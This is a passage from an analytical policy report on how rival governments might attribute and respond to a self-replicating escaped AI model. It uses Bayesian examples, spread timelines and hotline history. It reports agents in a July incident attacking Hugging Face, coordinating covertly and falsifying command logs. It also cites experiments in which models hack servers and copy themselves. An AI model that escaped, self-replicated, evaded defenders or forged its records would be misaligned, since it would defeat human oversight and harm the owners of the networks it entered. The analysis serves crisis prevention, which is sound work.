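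The design leaves two larger gaps. The exercise had no comparison group that knew the cause from the start, so it cannot measure how much the uncertainty changed players' choices. RAND suggested that players in future sessions might be able to attribute the attack quickly, which would provide such a comparison. The script also announced the true cause as a confirmed fact, whereas real officials would receive partial evidence from people they might not trust, and some would go on blaming China.

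The finding that the responses conflict is more reliable than the sample might suggest, because it depends mainly on what each response involves. The exercise cannot show how often real officials would pick the wrong response.

### Why the same evidence can lead to different culprits

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how two careful governments can disagree. In a hypothetical extension of the running case, investigators in B and in its ally, State C, both find copies of the model on servers in their countries. Each government has three suspects: a rival state (A), criminals or terrorists, and a rogue AI. Both have the same evidence, which is that nobody has made demands and no server seems to be controlling the copies.

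Before considering this evidence, each government has a prior for each suspect, its estimate of how likely that suspect is to be responsible. It multiplies each prior by the likelihood, the probability of seeing such evidence if that suspect is responsible. It then divides each result by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

| | Rival state | Criminals or terrorists | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
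| Likelihood of the evidence | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C's prior | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C's belief after the evidence | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| B's prior | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| B's belief after the evidence | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

For C, the three products are 0.05, 0.06 and 0.16, which add up to 0.27. Dividing 0.16 by 0.27 gives a 0.59 probability that the intruder is a rogue AI. B's products are 0.08, 0.03 and 0.04, so it still considers A the most likely culprit. Both governments have responded equally to the evidence, although C may think B is ignoring it. For each of them, the evidence made the odds of a rogue AI against a rival state eight times higher. B began with odds of 16 to 1 in favor of a rival state, which the evidence reduced to 2 to 1.

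Whether B should confront A also depends on which mistake would be worse. If trusting a real attacker is *n* times as bad as confronting an innocent state, B should confront A when it puts the probability of A's guilt above 1/(1 + *n*). When the mistakes are equally bad, this threshold is 1/2, so only B should confront A. When misplaced trust is five times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/6, and even C, which thinks A is probably innocent, should confront A.

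The two governments might also disagree about the likelihoods. B's intelligence service could argue that a competent state would hide its control server and make no demands so that its attack looked like an accident. If B therefore raises the likelihood for a rival state from 0.1 to 0.4, its belief in A's guilt is 0.82, slightly higher than before it saw any evidence. The argument has some merit, but it leaves A with almost no way to look innocent.

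An analyst can use this calculation to find out which disagreement matters. Technical experts can help when officials differ over likelihoods, because those depend on what an escaped AI would look like, but they have little to add when officials differ over priors, which depend on A's past conduct. The analyst should also be careful about counting related clues separately. An attacker that makes no demands may have less need for a control server, so treating the absence of demands and the absence of a server as independent evidence would shift both governments' estimates too far.

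### How officials may misread an AI incident

B's prior of 0.8 could be reasonable if A has a long record of hacking B. It could also come from the errors Jervis described in older crises, above all the tendency to see a rival as more unified and disciplined than it is. An AI incident can strengthen that impression, because agents that nobody directs may organize themselves in ways that look like a chain of command.

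In July, according to METR, one of OpenAI's agents became a coordinator and gave other agents hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while that agent was active. Many recipients passed on parts of their work. The agents also agreed on signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another. Hugging Face, which could see only the attack itself, described a swarm with "self-migrating command-and-control". Command-and-control is the usual term for how hackers direct their malware.

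In the Bayesian example, the absence of a control server was evidence for a rogue AI. If the escaped copies set up their own server, the same reasoning would mislead both governments. The invented likelihoods give a 0.9 chance of finding a server or a demand if a rival state is responsible, 0.8 if criminals or terrorists are, and only 0.2 if a rogue AI is. C would then put the probability of A's guilt at 0.62 and that of a rogue AI at 0.05. C would be badly wrong, even though it started out less suspicious than B and did the arithmetic correctly. The likelihoods should therefore come from people who know how groups of agents behave, and investigators should ask who is using a control server before treating it as proof of human direction.

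Companies can also look more coordinated than they are. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on July 17, it did not yet know that its own agents were the attackers. But its staff had noticed agents misbehaving in May and June. A foreign government that later pieced these events together might well conclude that OpenAI had known all along that its agents were responsible, and had made contact to find out how much Hugging Face knew.

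Another common error is to assume the worst when a rival's actions are ambiguous. Johnson connects this to the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe. A state that cannot tell whether its rival's measures are defensive may respond with countermeasures, which the rival may see as unprovoked hostility. In the running case, A might put its military hackers on alert at hour 48 to search for the copies. B, which already suspects A of an attack, would see A preparing its cyber forces and might put its own on alert.

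Assuming the worst is different from giving extra weight to the more harmful mistake. If C confronts A at a probability of 0.19 because misplaced trust would be five times as bad as a mistaken confrontation, it will change course when new evidence lowers the probability to 0.1. A government that treats the worst explanation as a fact will not respond to such evidence. An analyst can test for this by asking the team playing B, before the exercise begins, to name a finding that would change its mind.

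Officials may also mistake a company's acts for its government's. International lawyers distinguish the two more firmly than B's cabinet probably would. Malik and colleagues explain that a state is responsible for what its own organs do, even when an autonomous system fielded by its military carries out the act. For a private group, the usual test is whether the state had effective control of the particular operation, which is hard to prove. In its ruling on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that financing, organizing and equipping a group was not enough, nor was selecting its targets and planning the operation as a whole.

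By that test, A's government would not be responsible for the escape even if it had helped to fund the company. But if A's military hackers later broke into B's servers to delete the copies, that would be an act of the state. B might miss the difference, because someone who already blames A's government for the first intrusion will see the second as a continuation of it. B would have some grounds for suspicion, since a state can use a company as cover, and a cabinet wants to know what probably happened, not what a court could prove. But if B ignores the question of control, it treats the model's origin as proof of who sent it.

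Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua analyst who later wrote about the Hugging Face attack, warned before it happened that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand. Her warning appeared in an essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, June 2026).

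Xiao uses this to argue for cooperation. She addresses much of the argument to Washington, which she wants to stop treating China solely as a rival in AI. She does not test whether governments actually make this mistake, but RAND's players faced the same problem from the American side. They had no information about the culprit, and one of the main questions they raised was whether China was involved. Chinese officials investigating an attack by an American model would have at least as much reason to ask whether Washington was involved.

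### Tracing an agent to its model and owner

Investigators have traditionally attributed cyberattacks partly by technique, because hacking groups tend to reuse the same tools and methods. AI agents may make this much less reliable. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 experiments on simulated networks defended by AI agents. They told the attacking agents, which ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to imitate five well-known hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. In the ten experiments on a company network, the attackers always broke in, and 55 to 80 percent of the techniques they used appeared in the public profile of the group they were imitating.

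This doesn't show that the imitations would fool an experienced investigator. Many groups share techniques, so a high overlap with one group's profile doesn't rule out the others. The agents did not reproduce some of the groups' more distinctive methods, such as custom malware, and all the experiments used the same attacking model. The early stages of the attacks may be more relevant to the running case, because the agents used identical techniques to explore the network and gain entry whichever group they were imitating. At hour 36, B has seen only the beginning of the intrusion, so the techniques would give B little evidence of who was behind it.

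The model driving an agent can be easier to identify. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) describes a method for identifying the model behind a web-browsing agent from its actions on a page, with a score of up to 96 percent across 14 models. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) use decoy servers that offer something an attacker wants, such as passwords, if the agent first completes steps that seem routine, such as naming the model it runs on or writing a short record of a change. A program accepts the name the agent gives if it passes a basic check, and otherwise compares the agent's wording with samples from known models. Using both methods, the program identified the right model from 15 candidates about 90 percent of the time. When Pasquini and colleagues told agents to give a false name, the agents' writing still provided useful evidence of which model they ran on.

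These methods work best on models that investigators already know. A company's unreleased model would probably be missing from their samples, as the internal OpenAI model that drove much of the July attack would have been. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) cites earlier work in which a weaker model learned to mimic another's fingerprint, so imitation is possible here too. Unlike Hugging Face, B can examine the weights directly, because the escaped copies are on servers in its territory.

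Correctly identifying the model could still make the crisis worse. Suppose B's engineers prove that the copies came from A's company. In this invented example, the likelihood of that finding is 0.9 if A's government is responsible, 0.9 if the model escaped by itself and 0.3 if criminals are responsible. B's estimate of the probability that A's government is responsible would rise from 0.53 to 0.62, because the finding makes criminals a less likely cause without changing the odds between A's government and an escaped model. If the model had in fact escaped by itself, B's officials would have become more confident in the wrong answer after learning something true.

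Identifying the account behind an agent is another problem. Chocron and colleagues point out that the victim sees the harmful actions, while the company hosting the model has the records of who was using it. They propose that an authorized investigator place a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it. The company then searches its logs for that phrase within a narrow time window to find the responsible account. If the agent's operator might filter out an unusual phrase, the investigator can instead use a combination of features the agent needs for its task, such as a page's topic and style.

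This could help in cases like the July attack, in which the models ran on their developer's own systems. It would not work on the escaped copies in the running case, because they run on hijacked servers and the company has no record of what they read. The company's logs would mainly help establish what happened up to hour 0.

### What better evidence would reveal to a rival

B would benefit most from rapid analysis of the model, access to the company's logs and a joint examination of the infected servers. Access to records may be a greater obstacle than speed of analysis. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack on its systems in hours instead of days, but could not name the attacker until it compared its findings with OpenAI's. In the running case, the missing records are in another country, and each government would have to disclose secrets to obtain them.

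| Measure | What it could establish | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| B's engineers analyze a captured copy | Whose model it is and what it can do | B learns how A's best model works; if B shares the results, A learns that B can run and study it |
| A's company opens its logs to B | Whether anyone ordered or helped the escape | How the company trains, monitors and protects its models |
| A and B examine the infected servers together | How the copies got in and whether anyone is controlling them | B's weak points and methods of detection; A's investigative tools, and perhaps earlier spying on B |

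The logs are the best evidence on direction and intent, but interpreting them can take extensive access. METR's three investigators worked inside OpenAI and read the agents' private reasoning, which a victim cannot see. Even for this friendly inquiry, OpenAI restricted how much of that reasoning they could quote, to protect its trade secrets. The Decoder reports that METR had already called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. Investigators from a rival state would want at least as much access, and the company would have far more reason to refuse.

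Logs can also be false. The July agents found ways to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, and about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained such alterations, though all were small. B would also worry that A's government had edited the records. Suppose the logs show no human involvement, and B puts the likelihood of such logs at 0.9 if the model escaped by itself and 0.1 otherwise. B's belief in A's guilt would drop from 0.62 to 0.18. If B thinks a guilty A would probably forge the logs, and so uses 0.6 instead of 0.1 for the case where A's government is guilty, its belief would drop only to 0.56, and A would have exposed its company's secrets with little effect on B's suspicion.

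The company could make forgery harder by regularly depositing sealed records with an outside body that B also trusts. It would have to start before the crisis, because records deposited at hour 48 would prove little about hour 0. Independent investigators could then read the logs and answer only the questions both governments had agreed on, without showing either government the full logs.

A and B could also start by comparing small pieces of information, much as OpenAI and Hugging Face did with credentials, a server name and an account. For example, B could compute a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if any part of a file changes) of a captured copy, and A's company could check it against the hash of its own model. A match would confirm the model's origin without transferring any logs or weights. However, B would have to admit that it held a copy, and the test would fail if the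 copy had altered itself. A match alone might only deepen B's suspicion of A's government, so A should be ready to offer evidence at the same time about who, if anyone, gave the order.

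## Modeling time pressure

Gathering that evidence takes hours or days, and B's cabinet may have to choose a response before it arrives. An analyst can see where time is short by plotting six processes on one timeline: the spread of the system, its detection, the company's report to its government, attribution, each cabinet's decision, and contact between the two states.

### Six clocks on one timeline

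The running case already sets the hours for spread, detection, reporting and attribution. To fill in the other two clocks, suppose B asks A for an explanation at hour 40, A denies responsibility at hour 44 and corrects itself at hour 56, and B's cabinet has given itself until hour 66 to choose a response.

| Hour | Clock | Event (all invented) | Copies, if nobody removes any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spread | The first copy escapes | 1 |
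| 30 | Detection | The company notices | 8 |
| 36 | Detection | B finds intrusions | 12 |
| 40 | Contact | B asks A for an explanation | 16 |
| 44 | Contact | A denies responsibility | 21 |
| 48 | Reporting | The company tells A's government | 28 |
| 56 | Contact | A corrects its denial | 49 |
| 66 | Decision | B's cabinet chooses a response | 97 |
| 168 | Attribution | Investigators establish the cause | 114,000 |

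The dangerous periods are three gaps between events on different clocks, and an analyst who listed only how long each process takes would miss them. From hour 36 to hour 48, B knows of the intrusions and A's government does not, so A's denial is honest but false. From hour 48 to hour 56, A's officials know that the denial was false and B's officials do not. If B learns the truth from someone else in those eight hours, A will look as if it lied. B's cabinet then decides 102 hours before anyone has established the cause.

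### Doubling time and reporting delay

The analyst can change one clock at a time to see which matters more. Suppose the company always notices at hour 30, and B notices once about 12 copies exist. Reaching 12 copies takes 3.6 doublings, so B notices at hour 3.6*d*, where *d* is the doubling time in hours. If the company takes *r* hours to report, A's government learns of the escape at hour 30 + *r*. B therefore knows before A's government does by

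30 + *r* − 3.6*d* hours.

A doubling time of 10 hours and a reporting delay of 18 hours produce the 12-hour gap in the running case. If the gap is negative, A's government learns first.

| Doubling time | Reporting delay | Copies when A's government learns | Who knows first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | None | 64 | B, by 12 hours |
| 5 hours | 18 hours | 776 | B, by 30 hours |
| 10 hours | None | 8 | A's government, by 6 hours |
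| 10 hours | 18 hours | 28 | B, by 12 hours |
| 20 hours | None | 3 | A's government, by 42 hours |
| 20 hours | 18 hours | 5 | A's government, by 24 hours |

The doubling time affects the number of copies much more than the reporting delay does. Halving the doubling time from 10 hours to 5 raises the number at hour 48 from 28 to 776, whereas the 18-hour reporting delay only raises the number from 8 to 28. The two matter about equally for the false denial, since halving the doubling time lengthens B's lead by 18 hours, the same as the whole reporting delay.

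A government can set the reporting delay in advance, but it has little control over how fast an escaped model spreads. In the running case, a rule that companies must report within six hours would close the gap. If the copies doubled every five hours, even an immediate report would leave A's government 12 hours behind B, and A would avoid a false denial only if its officials initially said they did not know.

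### Evidence on the speed of spread

The 10-hour doubling time is invented, but experiments from 2026 help show whether it is reasonable. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI models broke into test servers and installed working copies of a model there. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. In one run, a model copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made a third in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

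If every copy made another each hour, one copy would become about a billion by hour 30. The experiment's conditions were far too easy for that to be a forecast. The servers had simple weaknesses and no defenses, and the researchers told the models which server to attack. Even so, the model that completed the chain produced a working copy in only a third of the main-test attempts it did not refuse. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips.

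*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) reports a second experiment, with much slower growth. An AI-driven program ran unattended for a week in an isolated network of 33 machines. Over 15 runs, it spread to an average of about 20 machines, or 62 percent. Going from one machine to 21 in a week means one doubling every 38 hours. The program would probably spread faster with a stronger model than the small 2025 one it used, but every machine had a known weakness and nobody was defending the network.

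The shape of the growth in this experiment matters as much as its speed. The number of machines rose roughly linearly, then slowed as the program ran out of easy targets. If the copies in the running case also grew linearly and still reached 28 at hour 48, there would be about 95 at hour 168 instead of 114,000.

Well-defended networks take longer to enter, but that may soon change. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which two OpenAI models tried to take over a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports median times of 15.4 hours for the newer model and 42.6 hours for the older one. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The models had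 their safeguards switched off and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them some extra access at the start.

In April, the best result on AISI's tests had been three successes in ten attempts on a weakly defended network, a task AISI estimated would take human experts 20 hours. Analysts should therefore recheck any assumed doubling time whenever a stronger model appears.

If each copy needed 15.4 hours to break into a new network and one more hour to install another copy, the number of copies would double about every 16 hours and reach roughly 1,200 in a week. At the speed of the fastest run, it would double about every six hours. A doubling time of ten hours is a reasonable middle value for a model this capable, but the evidence does not rule out a much higher or lower one. One break-in might give access to hundreds of suitable computers or to none.

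B's discovery of a copy at hour 36 is early but believable. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organizations to detect an intrusion, but each additional copy gives defenders another chance. Suppose every copy has the same constant risk of discovery, and a single copy would have an even chance of being found within 10 days. With the number of copies doubling every 10 hours, there is an even chance that someone has found one by hour 41. If half the copies are in B, there is an even chance that B has found one by hour 51.

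### What would slow the copies

In practice, the copies would run short of computers. Suppose they can reach only 1,000 suitable machines, and growth slows in proportion to the share they already occupy. There would still be 27 copies at hour 48, but only about 990 at hour 168. A hardware shortage would greatly limit the eventual damage but hardly change the first two days, when A and B are most likely to misunderstand each other.

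Defenders would also remove copies. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, adapt an equation that ecologists use for animal populations. In the simplest version, each copy tries to create more copies during a period of length τ. It succeeds with probability *q* and then adds κ copies on average, while defenders remove a fraction μ of the existing copies. The number grows if κ*q* is greater than μ, and the doubling time is

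τ × ln 2 / (κ*q* − μ).

As an invented example, let τ be 5 hours, κ be 1, *q* be 0.45 and μ be 0.10. The number of copies then doubles about every 10 hours. If defenders remove 28 percent of the copies each period instead of 10 percent, the doubling time rises to about 20 hours. If they remove more than 45 percent, the number of copies falls.

Copies that work together may be harder to stop. In Crawley and Tanaka's main model, a larger group is more likely to succeed because its members share the work and their discoveries. This creates a critical population size, below which the group shrinks and above which it grows, even though no individual copy becomes more capable. In one of their examples, a group of 16 would die out but a group of more than about 463 would keep growing.

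Such a threshold would give A and B a deadline. Suppose they could together remove copies fast enough to make 463 the critical number. The running case reaches that number at about hour 89, so the same effort would work if it began at hour 48 and fail if it began at hour 96. Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy model and do not know whether any real group of agents is near a threshold. They also assume that computers never run short and that defenders always remove the same fraction of copies. If larger groups were easier to detect, it would be less clear that delay helps the copies.

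### How haste changes decisions

A short deadline eliminates any option that takes longer to arrange. Suppose B's cabinet first meets at hour 42, leaving 24 hours before its deadline. Cutting network links to A would take one hour, attacking A's computers 12 hours, and arranging a joint examination of the infected servers 48 hours, so only the two hostile options fit. Smith and colleagues report that players in RAND's exercises considered international cooperation necessary but thought it would be difficult to set up communication in the time available. If A and B had agreed on procedures in advance and could start a joint examination within 20 hours, B's cabinet could consider it too.

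The analyst should also ask what set the deadline. If a copy of the AI system is about to reach a hospital network, the deadline is real. State B's deadline of hour 66 might come only from a promise to the press, in which case the cabinet could extend it.

Haste also makes officials check less. *Preventing a flash war*, an essay on military AI from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, considers commanders who receive an AI system's warning of an invasion along with several suggested responses. With only minutes to act, they could not verify the warning or consult their plans, so they might accept the system's judgment, and human approval could become a formality. This danger is greater for an officer who finds a copy on a missile-warning network than for B's cabinet, which has a day rather than minutes.

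Governments can save time by delegating authority before a crisis. If B's officials need 18 hours to approve disconnecting infected servers, the number of copies grows by a factor of 3.5 in that time. Letting network operators disconnect the servers themselves would avoid most of that growth. Delegating the authority to attack is much riskier. Suppose A believes that 15 of B's commanders can each launch a cyberattack on A's data centers, and that each has a 3 percent chance of doing so without orders. A would put the chance of at least one attack at 37 percent. That is above the limit of 1/3 in the basic two-state game, so A should strike first even if it is sure that B's cabinet wants peace. A sensible rule would be to delegate only steps that are easy to reverse and stay within the country's own borders.

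Automation goes further and removes the approval altogether. Gruetzemacher argues that governments and companies could install his automatic circuit breakers now with fairly little political difficulty. Some of the more drastic ones would separate infrastructure across borders. In the running case, a breaker that cut the links carrying B's traffic would move A to the fourth rung of its ladder without any official deciding to go there.

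Automatic responses on both sides could also provoke each other. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law compares this to the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones stock index fell by more than 9 percent within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. Human investors made it worse by selling too. Exchanges later introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual stocks. The essay proposes a treaty that would require military AI systems to pause or reduce attacks when a conflict intensifies too quickly, while leaving surveillance running.

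The comparison has limits, some of which the essay acknowledges. No authority can stop both armies the way a stock exchange can stop everyone from trading. An aggressor might also keep its attacks just below the level that triggers a pause. If an AI has escaped, its copies would keep spreading while the two states paused, so any such agreement would have to let each state go on deleting copies on its own territory.

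### When waiting for information is worth the cost

More time is useful to B only if it brings information that could change B's decision. In the earlier Bayesian example, B assigned a 0.53 probability to A's government being responsible after seeing the first evidence. Suppose B must now either confront A or work with it, and that either choice results in a loss of 1 if mistaken. If B decides immediately, it should confront A, with an expected loss of 0.47.

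B could instead wait for a forensic test. In this invented case, the test clears A with probability 0.9 if A is innocent and 0.2 if A is guilty. If B follows the result, its chance of a mistake is 0.47 × 0.1 + 0.53 × 0.2, or about 0.15. The test therefore lowers the chance of a mistake by about 0.32, and B should wait if the delay would do less harm than this reduction prevents.

If damage is proportional to the number of copies, and the number doubles every 10 hours, each day of delay does about 5.3 times as much damage as the day before. Suppose the damage from the first day of waiting is 0.1. The damage from the second is then 0.53, for a total of 0.63, so B should wait for a test that takes one day but not for one that takes two. If B can slow the spread so that the copies double every 20 hours, the total damage from two days of waiting is only about 0.20, and the longer test becomes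 worthwhile.

A good test may still be useless to a very suspicious government. If B thinks misplaced trust would be five times as bad as a mistaken confrontation, its threshold for confronting A is 1/6, or about 0.17, as calculated earlier. A result that cleared A would lower B's estimate only to 0.20, which is still above that threshold. B would confront A whatever the test found, so it would gain nothing by waiting for the result.

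### No-regret actions and a rival's reaction

B does not have to do nothing while it waits. A no-regret action is a step worth taking whatever the cause of the incident turns out to be. Smith and colleagues list three that RAND's players identified:

- strengthening cyberdefenses around critical infrastructure and military assets, such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centers that may be compromised
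- making plans to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

A step that suits every possible cause may still alarm a rival.

| Action | What might alarm a rival | How to reduce the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting water, power and hospitals | Little, unless it looks like preparation to survive retaliation | Announce it as a response to the incident |
| Protecting military command systems | It resembles preparation for war | Keep forces at their normal level of alert |
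| Isolating suspect data centers | Foreign customers lose service, and evidence may disappear | Warn the customers and preserve the records |
| Planning to disable robots and vehicles | The plan may target products that the rival's companies make | Include the manufacturers in the planning |

The last action is riskier than it first appears. The players noted many robots may be imported, so a government would need help from foreign companies to shut them down. If B disabled thousands of vehicles made in A, A might see this as an attack on its trade. The players also doubted that the US government could shut down particular systems selectively, and some thought off switches would have to be physical in case the software was compromised. Planning a shutdown is a no-regret action, but carrying it out could cause serious harm if the machines turned out to be safe.

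The analyst should judge each action, like each rung of the ladder, by its most alarming plausible interpretation. Isolating infected data centers in B passes this test at hour 36 if they serve mainly customers in B. It slows the copies, and A loses very little. Strengthening military command systems is more doubtful at that hour, because A's officials do not yet know about the escape and would see B's armed forces preparing without knowing why.

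## Signals, warnings and hotlines

B could explain its military preparations, and A could admit that one of its companies has lost control of a model. Either message would help only if the other government received it in time and believed it. Being believed is harder, because a government that blames an incident on an AI acting without its orders may be telling the truth, or it may be hiding an attack behind a story that nobody can quickly check.

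### False claims of accident

Governments have told false cover stories before. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. US officials assumed the pilot was dead and announced that a weather research aircraft had strayed off course after its pilot reported oxygen trouble. Two days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, revealed that the pilot was alive and in Soviet custody, and a summit in Paris soon collapsed.

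A claim of accident can also be partly true. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, Beijing called it a civilian weather airship that the wind had blown off course. American officials identified it as a surveillance craft, but some later told reporters that the wind might have changed its route. Similarly, if A's intelligence service had been testing the model as a weapon when it escaped, A could truthfully call the escape an accident and still mislead B about the weapons test.

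A bare denial is weak evidence of innocence. In the earlier invented example, B put the probability that A's government was responsible at 0.53. Suppose an innocent A would deny ordering the intrusion with probability 0.9 and a guilty A with probability 0.8. By Bayes' rule, a denial then lowers B's estimate only to 0.50.

B learns more from an early admission than from a late one. At hour 48, B has not traced the copies to A's company, and a guilty A might stay silent in the hope that B never will. If an innocent A has a 0.5 probability of volunteering that the model came from its company, and a guilty A has a 0.1 probability, an admission lowers B's estimate of the probability that A is guilty to 0.18. Once B's engineers have traced the copies, both kinds of government would admit the model's origin, so B would learn almost nothing from the admission.

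### Acts that a liar would find too expensive

A costly signal is a message backed by a sacrifice or risk that a dishonest sender would be unwilling to accept. James Fearon's 1997 article *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* distinguishes two ways for a government to make a threat believable. It can sink costs by immediately spending resources it will never recover, for example by mobilizing troops. Or it can tie its hands by exposing itself to a penalty if it later fails to keep its word, as when a leader makes a public commitment that voters would punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this raises the risk of war because it makes backing down harder.

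Fearon was writing about threats to fight, which work differently from claims of innocence. A state that is willing to fight usually cares more about what is in dispute than a bluffer does, so it will accept greater losses to prove its resolve. But a guilty A may want B's trust even more than an innocent A does, because that trust would protect A's operation as well as prevent retaliation.

Suppose being believed is worth 5 to an innocent A and 8 to a guilty one. Both would accept a sunk cost of 4, but only the guilty A would accept one of 6. An innocent A therefore cannot distinguish itself through a sunk cost that is the same for both, and needs acts that would cause a guilty A a larger loss.

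| What A does (all figures invented) | Cost to an innocent A | Cost to a guilty A | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies involvement | 0 | 0 | Both |
| Shuts down the company's data centers for a week | 4 | 4 | Both |
| Opens the company's logs | 3 | 9 | Only an innocent A |
| Admits inspectors whom both sides have chosen | 4 | 12 | Only an innocent A |
| Promises compensation worth 20 if its government turns out to be responsible | 0 | 20 × the chance of exposure | Only an innocent A, if the chance of exposure is above 40 percent |

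Shutting down the data centers is almost purely a sunk-cost signal. It is expensive and visible, but a guilty A could afford it too. The shutdown may still be useful as a test. If B suspects that the machines there are directing the intrusion, it can watch whether the copies behave differently once the machines are off. If nothing changes, B can rule out those machines, though A could be directing the copies from somewhere else. A should announce the shutdown beforehand to avoid alarming B.

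If A opens its logs or admits inspectors, it gives up trade secrets that it can't take back, and if it is guilty it also risks exposure. That extra risk makes the signal informative, unless A can forge its logs well enough to avoid exposure. Inspectors are harder to fool, but they could not report before B's cabinet decides at hour 66. A could publicly offer to admit them before then, which would tie A's hands because withdrawing the offer would look like a confession.

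The credibility of A's promise to pay compensation depends on how likely B is to discover the truth eventually. If B had only a one-in-four chance of proving A's guilt, a liar would expect to pay 5 on average and would still make the promise. Better forensic methods therefore make A's promises more credible as well as helping B investigate, even if the results arrive long after the crisis.

### Why a government may say nothing

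An innocent government may prefer silence to any of these signals. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, Soviet authorities made no public announcement for more than two days. By then, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Later that year, governments adopted a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents whose radiation could harm other countries.

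A would have similar reasons to keep quiet. The escape would embarrass officials who had called the company's models safe, and foreign victims could use an admission to claim damages. A useful warning would also describe what the model can do and how it breaks into networks, which B's spies would want to know. B might also exploit the warning by keeping a copy of the model, demanding concessions in return for help, or pressing a claim elsewhere while A was distracted.

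An analyst can turn these motives into a rule. Let *D* be the harm A suffers by admitting the escape, *G* the value of B's help, *H* the extra harm if B discovers that A concealed it, and *q* the chance of that discovery. A should warn B if

*q* > (*D* − *G*)/*H*.

If *D* is 4, *G* is 1 and *H* is 10, A should warn B when the chance of discovery is above 30 percent. If the two governments had agreed beforehand that nobody could use a prompt warning as evidence in a claim for damages, *D* might fall to 2, which would lower the threshold to 10 percent. Such an agreement would lead to more warnings than faster equipment would, because it would make A more willing to send them.

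### What earlier channels did

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages traveled. Ruhl (2024) recounts in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* that the Soviet embassy sent its telegrams to the Western Union office by messenger, and the ambassador could only hope he went straight there. The new line carried typed text, not speech. Freeman and McFarland (2026) report in *Seatbelts for Speeders* that the two governments used it dozens of times.

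One early use of the hotline resembles what A would need to do. During the 1967 Six-Day War, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier that American carrier aircraft were flying to the scene to investigate. This gave Moscow an explanation for a movement that might otherwise have looked like American intervention. According to Ruhl, a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents stressed using the hotline to discuss them and also covered warnings of planned missile launches.

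The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement let specialists settle most problems between the American and Soviet navies without involving a president. The two countries' ships and aircraft had been harassing each other, sometimes colliding. The navies agreed on rules, such as not simulating attacks on each other's ships, and their officers met every year to review violations. Ruhl notes that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, has cited the agreement as a model for managing competition with the United States.

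In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centers, which exchange routine notices of events such as missile launches. Because the staff handle these notices regularly, they know the equipment works and can recognize an unusual message. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centers for warnings about cyber incidents too.

It is hard to say how much danger any of these channels averted because, as Ruhl points out, most crisis messages remain classified and nobody can rerun the Cold War without a hotline. The *Liberty* message supports the narrower claim that a government can use a trusted line to explain an alarming act while it is happening.

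### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have had a telephone link for their presidents since 1998 and a defense telephone link since 2008. They added a cybercrime hotline in 2016. Freeman and McFarland, who study Chinese foreign policy, describe what happened when officials tried to communicate during crises.

| Year | Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
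| 1999 | American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refused President Bill Clinton's call for several days, and China suspended military contacts |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided | China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledged American radio messages, then ignored them |
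| 2020 | China feared an American attack before the US election | The top American general reassured his counterpart over the defense link |
| 2022 | The speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan | The defense secretary and the top general could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shot down the Chinese balloon | China's defense minister refused the defense secretary's call |

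The 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is the closest precedent for the running case. The American government said the bombing was a mistake caused by faulty target information. It had a telephone link to Beijing and later paid compensation, but Chinese leaders did not accept the explanation.

The defense link is also slow. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, report that a caller must give 48 hours' notice. If A and B had the same rule and A requested a call at hour 48, the call could not begin before hour 96. B's cabinet would have chosen its response 30 hours earlier, and up to 776 copies could exist by then.

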